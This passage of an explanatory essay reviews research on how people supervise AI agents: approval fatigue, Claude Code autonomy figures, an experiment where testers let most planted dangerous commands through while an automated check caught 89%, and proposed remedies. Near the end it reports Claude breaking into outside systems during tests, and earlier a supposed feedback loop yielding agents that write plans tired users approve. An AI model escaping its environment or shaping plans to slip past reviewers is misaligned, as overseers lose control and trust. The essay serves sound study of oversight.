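The best evidence they cite for a loss of skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, but the researchers examined only colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures.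 In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures.

If the AI caused that drop, the loss is serious, because a missed growth can turn into cancer. But the study was not randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. The AI in the study also pointed out possible growths but took no action itself, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

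Most evidence on how people supervise AI agents concerns the shortcuts they take. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents. The developers said they found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and some treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Besides checking finished work, they also worked to prevent problems. Seventeen interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many mistakes they let through.

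Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and train the next version on them. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce agents that write such plans. Supervision would then get worse even if no developer intended it. The researchers present this as a possibility and don't document a case.

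### How people supervise a coding agent

Most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

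Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this, since the most common one (32%) was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. However, Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data also can't show how many mistakes they missed.

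People also supervised agents less on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Later figures suggest that people pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of its requests to take an action. That fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may approve 97% of actions because nearly all of them are harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show whether they would catch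 a dangerous one.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

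The testers would have added little to the automated check. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own files. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence that the check stops prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

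### Reviewing 1,000 actions or only 50

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and ten of them, spread evenly over time, are harmful. A reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions in her first 50 reviews, then tires and catches only 30% of those that come later.

If she reviews everything, she catches on average 0.4 of the 0.5 harmful actions in the first 50, and 2.85 of the 9.5 in the other 950. In total, she catches about 3.3 of the ten.

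If she reviews only the 50 actions that software ranks as riskiest, she does not tire. The result depends on how many of the ten harmful actions are among those 50.

| What she reviews | Harmful actions she sees | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| The 50 riskiest, if the ranking finds eight of the ten | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| The 50 riskiest, if the ranking finds four of the ten | 4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
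| 50 actions chosen at random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

With a good ranking, the supervisor catches almost twice as many harmful actions as she would by reviewing everything, for a twentieth of the work. If the ranking finds only four of the ten harmful actions, the two methods work about equally well. With a worse ranking, selective review is more dangerous than reviewing everything, because nobody looks at the other 950 actions.

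The assumed rates of 80% and 30% are much higher than those in Anthropic's experiment. If she caught 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% afterwards, she would catch about 0.6 of the ten by reviewing everything, and about 1.4 by reviewing 50 actions that include eight harmful ones. She would probably be more alert if about one request in six were harmful, so 1.4 may be too low. Even so, a reviewer this inattentive shouldn't be the last protection against serious harm.

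Identifying actions that can't be undone may be easier than predicting which ones are harmful. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible, or about eight in 1,000. A reviewer with time to check 50 of every 1,000 actions could check all eight. But nearly half the actions in that sample were software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for a personal assistant that sends messages all day.

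### Remedies for developers and employers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to treat the supervisor's attention as a scarce resource. Their proposals include:

| Who acts | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Have the user record her own decision before she sees the agent's | Keeps the agent's answer from shaping hers |
| Developer | Pause before consequential steps and offer alternatives | Makes her choose instead of just clicking "yes" |
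| Developer | Group related actions into one review | Lets her judge the work as a whole |
| Developer | Use software to check anything that needs no judgment | Saves her attention for what does |
| Employer | Plant known errors in the agent's work | Shows whether reviewers are still catching mistakes |
| Employer | Schedule breaks, shifts and changes of task | Limits fatigue |
| Employer | Have staff regularly do the work without AI | Preserves the skill they need to judge it |
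| Employer | Separate reviewers from people who benefit from approval | Removes a reason to wave things through |

Some of these measures have long been used elsewhere. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test baggage screeners. A firm that uses an agent to issue refunds could slip in a few bad refunds and give reviewers a break when they start to miss them. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff. They also cite evidence that people may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. They collected these measures from earlier research and haven't tested how well they work together.

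They expect some readers to object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Others may hope that clearer explanations will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these can help, but warn that an explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer, and that no screen design prevents the fatigue of a long shift. They also say nobody has yet demonstrated that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary, as some expect.

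Households can benefit from the measures for developers, but most of the other measures assume an employer. Someone who supervises their own agent can't rotate to another desk, and they are both the reviewer and the person who wants the job finished. Spending limits and narrow permissions matter more for them, because these work even when they aren't paying attention.

### Replies from defenders of autonomy

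One reply, drawing on Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, is that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent and match it to the stakes. Anthropic adds that requiring people to approve every action will "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Such a rule would suit Anthropic, which sells agents that run for hours, but its experiment does support the point about approvals. Proponents of this reply accept that more autonomy can bring more risk and reject only the idea that one limit suits every task. They don't say who should judge the stakes when a bystander would bear the loss.

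Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes another approach, in which people delegate authority by contract and verify the result. A contract for the dishwasher repair could set a price limit, forbid the agent to share the owner's address with anyone but the repairer, and withhold payment until the machine drains. Nobody would have to watch each step. This works best when checking the result is much easier than doing the job, and less well for a negotiation, where the owner can't tell whether the agent missed a better deal. Verification can also be too narrow, as it was for the developers who took a passed test as proof that the code was correct. And a contract between an agent and its user won't protect anyone else unless someone writes in protections for them.

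Opponents of a ban also argue that it would deny help to people who can't get it from other people. Mitchell and colleagues themselves give the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate a busy staircase. Utah's prescription agent may be most useful to people with no regular doctor. But the ban the paper proposes would not affect Utah's agent, because that agent can't write new code.

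The argument is stronger for coding agents. Anthropic found that people outside software professions achieved a verified success in 29% of the sessions in which Claude Code produced code, compared with 34% for software professionals. Claude judged success from transcripts, so the figures don't show whether the programs were useful afterwards. Still, a shop owner who can't afford a programmer may now be able to get a working stock list. She can't review the code, so running the program where it can reach only a copy of her data would protect her much more than asking her to approve it.

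The last reply is that people make bad decisions too. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues concede that hunger, mood and lack of sleep don't affect agents as they affect people. But for most jobs that people might give a general agent, nobody has measured how often people fail, so an agent's failure rate can't be compared with theirs. How widely failures spread also matters, because a fault in a popular model can affect millions of users on the same day, while a careless clerk's mistakes affect one shop.

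### Whether the two papers fit together

The 2025 paper recommends partly autonomous agents because people keep some control over them. If control means approving actions, the 2026 paper undermines that recommendation. An agent whose user approves everything without reading is unsupervised in practice. It may be more dangerous than an agent that openly runs unsupervised, because people assume someone is checking it. The user may also take the blame for a mistake they had little chance of noticing, as Smith did with his 72 eggs.

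The papers fit together better if control means limits that software outside the agent enforces. The scale in the 2025 paper is mostly about what an agent's code can do, and an agent can't use a function it lacks, even when its user is too tired to supervise it well. But neither paper relies on limits alone. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to be able to say "no" to an agent, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that someone must supervise agents as they work because no test can anticipate everything they might do. The 2026 paper calls on developers and employers to make supervision work, but doesn't repeat the call for a ban. It also notes that people rarely ask whether supervision is even possible for a given system. Together, the two papers make a good case for not running an agent when supervision isn't possible and no outside limit can contain the damage.

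None of the replies disputes that safety failures spread to privacy, money and other people. The claim that risk grows with an agent's control still holds, but removing a person's approval needn't make an agent more dangerous if a better check replaces it, as auto mode apparently did. Removing approval without replacing it usually does increase the danger.

The premise that agents can write code to get around their limits is also still partly true. Developers can run an agent's code in a closed environment, but they can be wrong about how closed it is, as they were when Claude broke into outside systems during the tests.

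The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the weakest, because coding agents already do useful work for people who can't program. Without that claim, the argument doesn't justify a complete ban. The other three claims support a narrower rule that nobody should let an agent write and run its own code unless something outside the agent limits what that code can access and somebody has tested that the limit holds.
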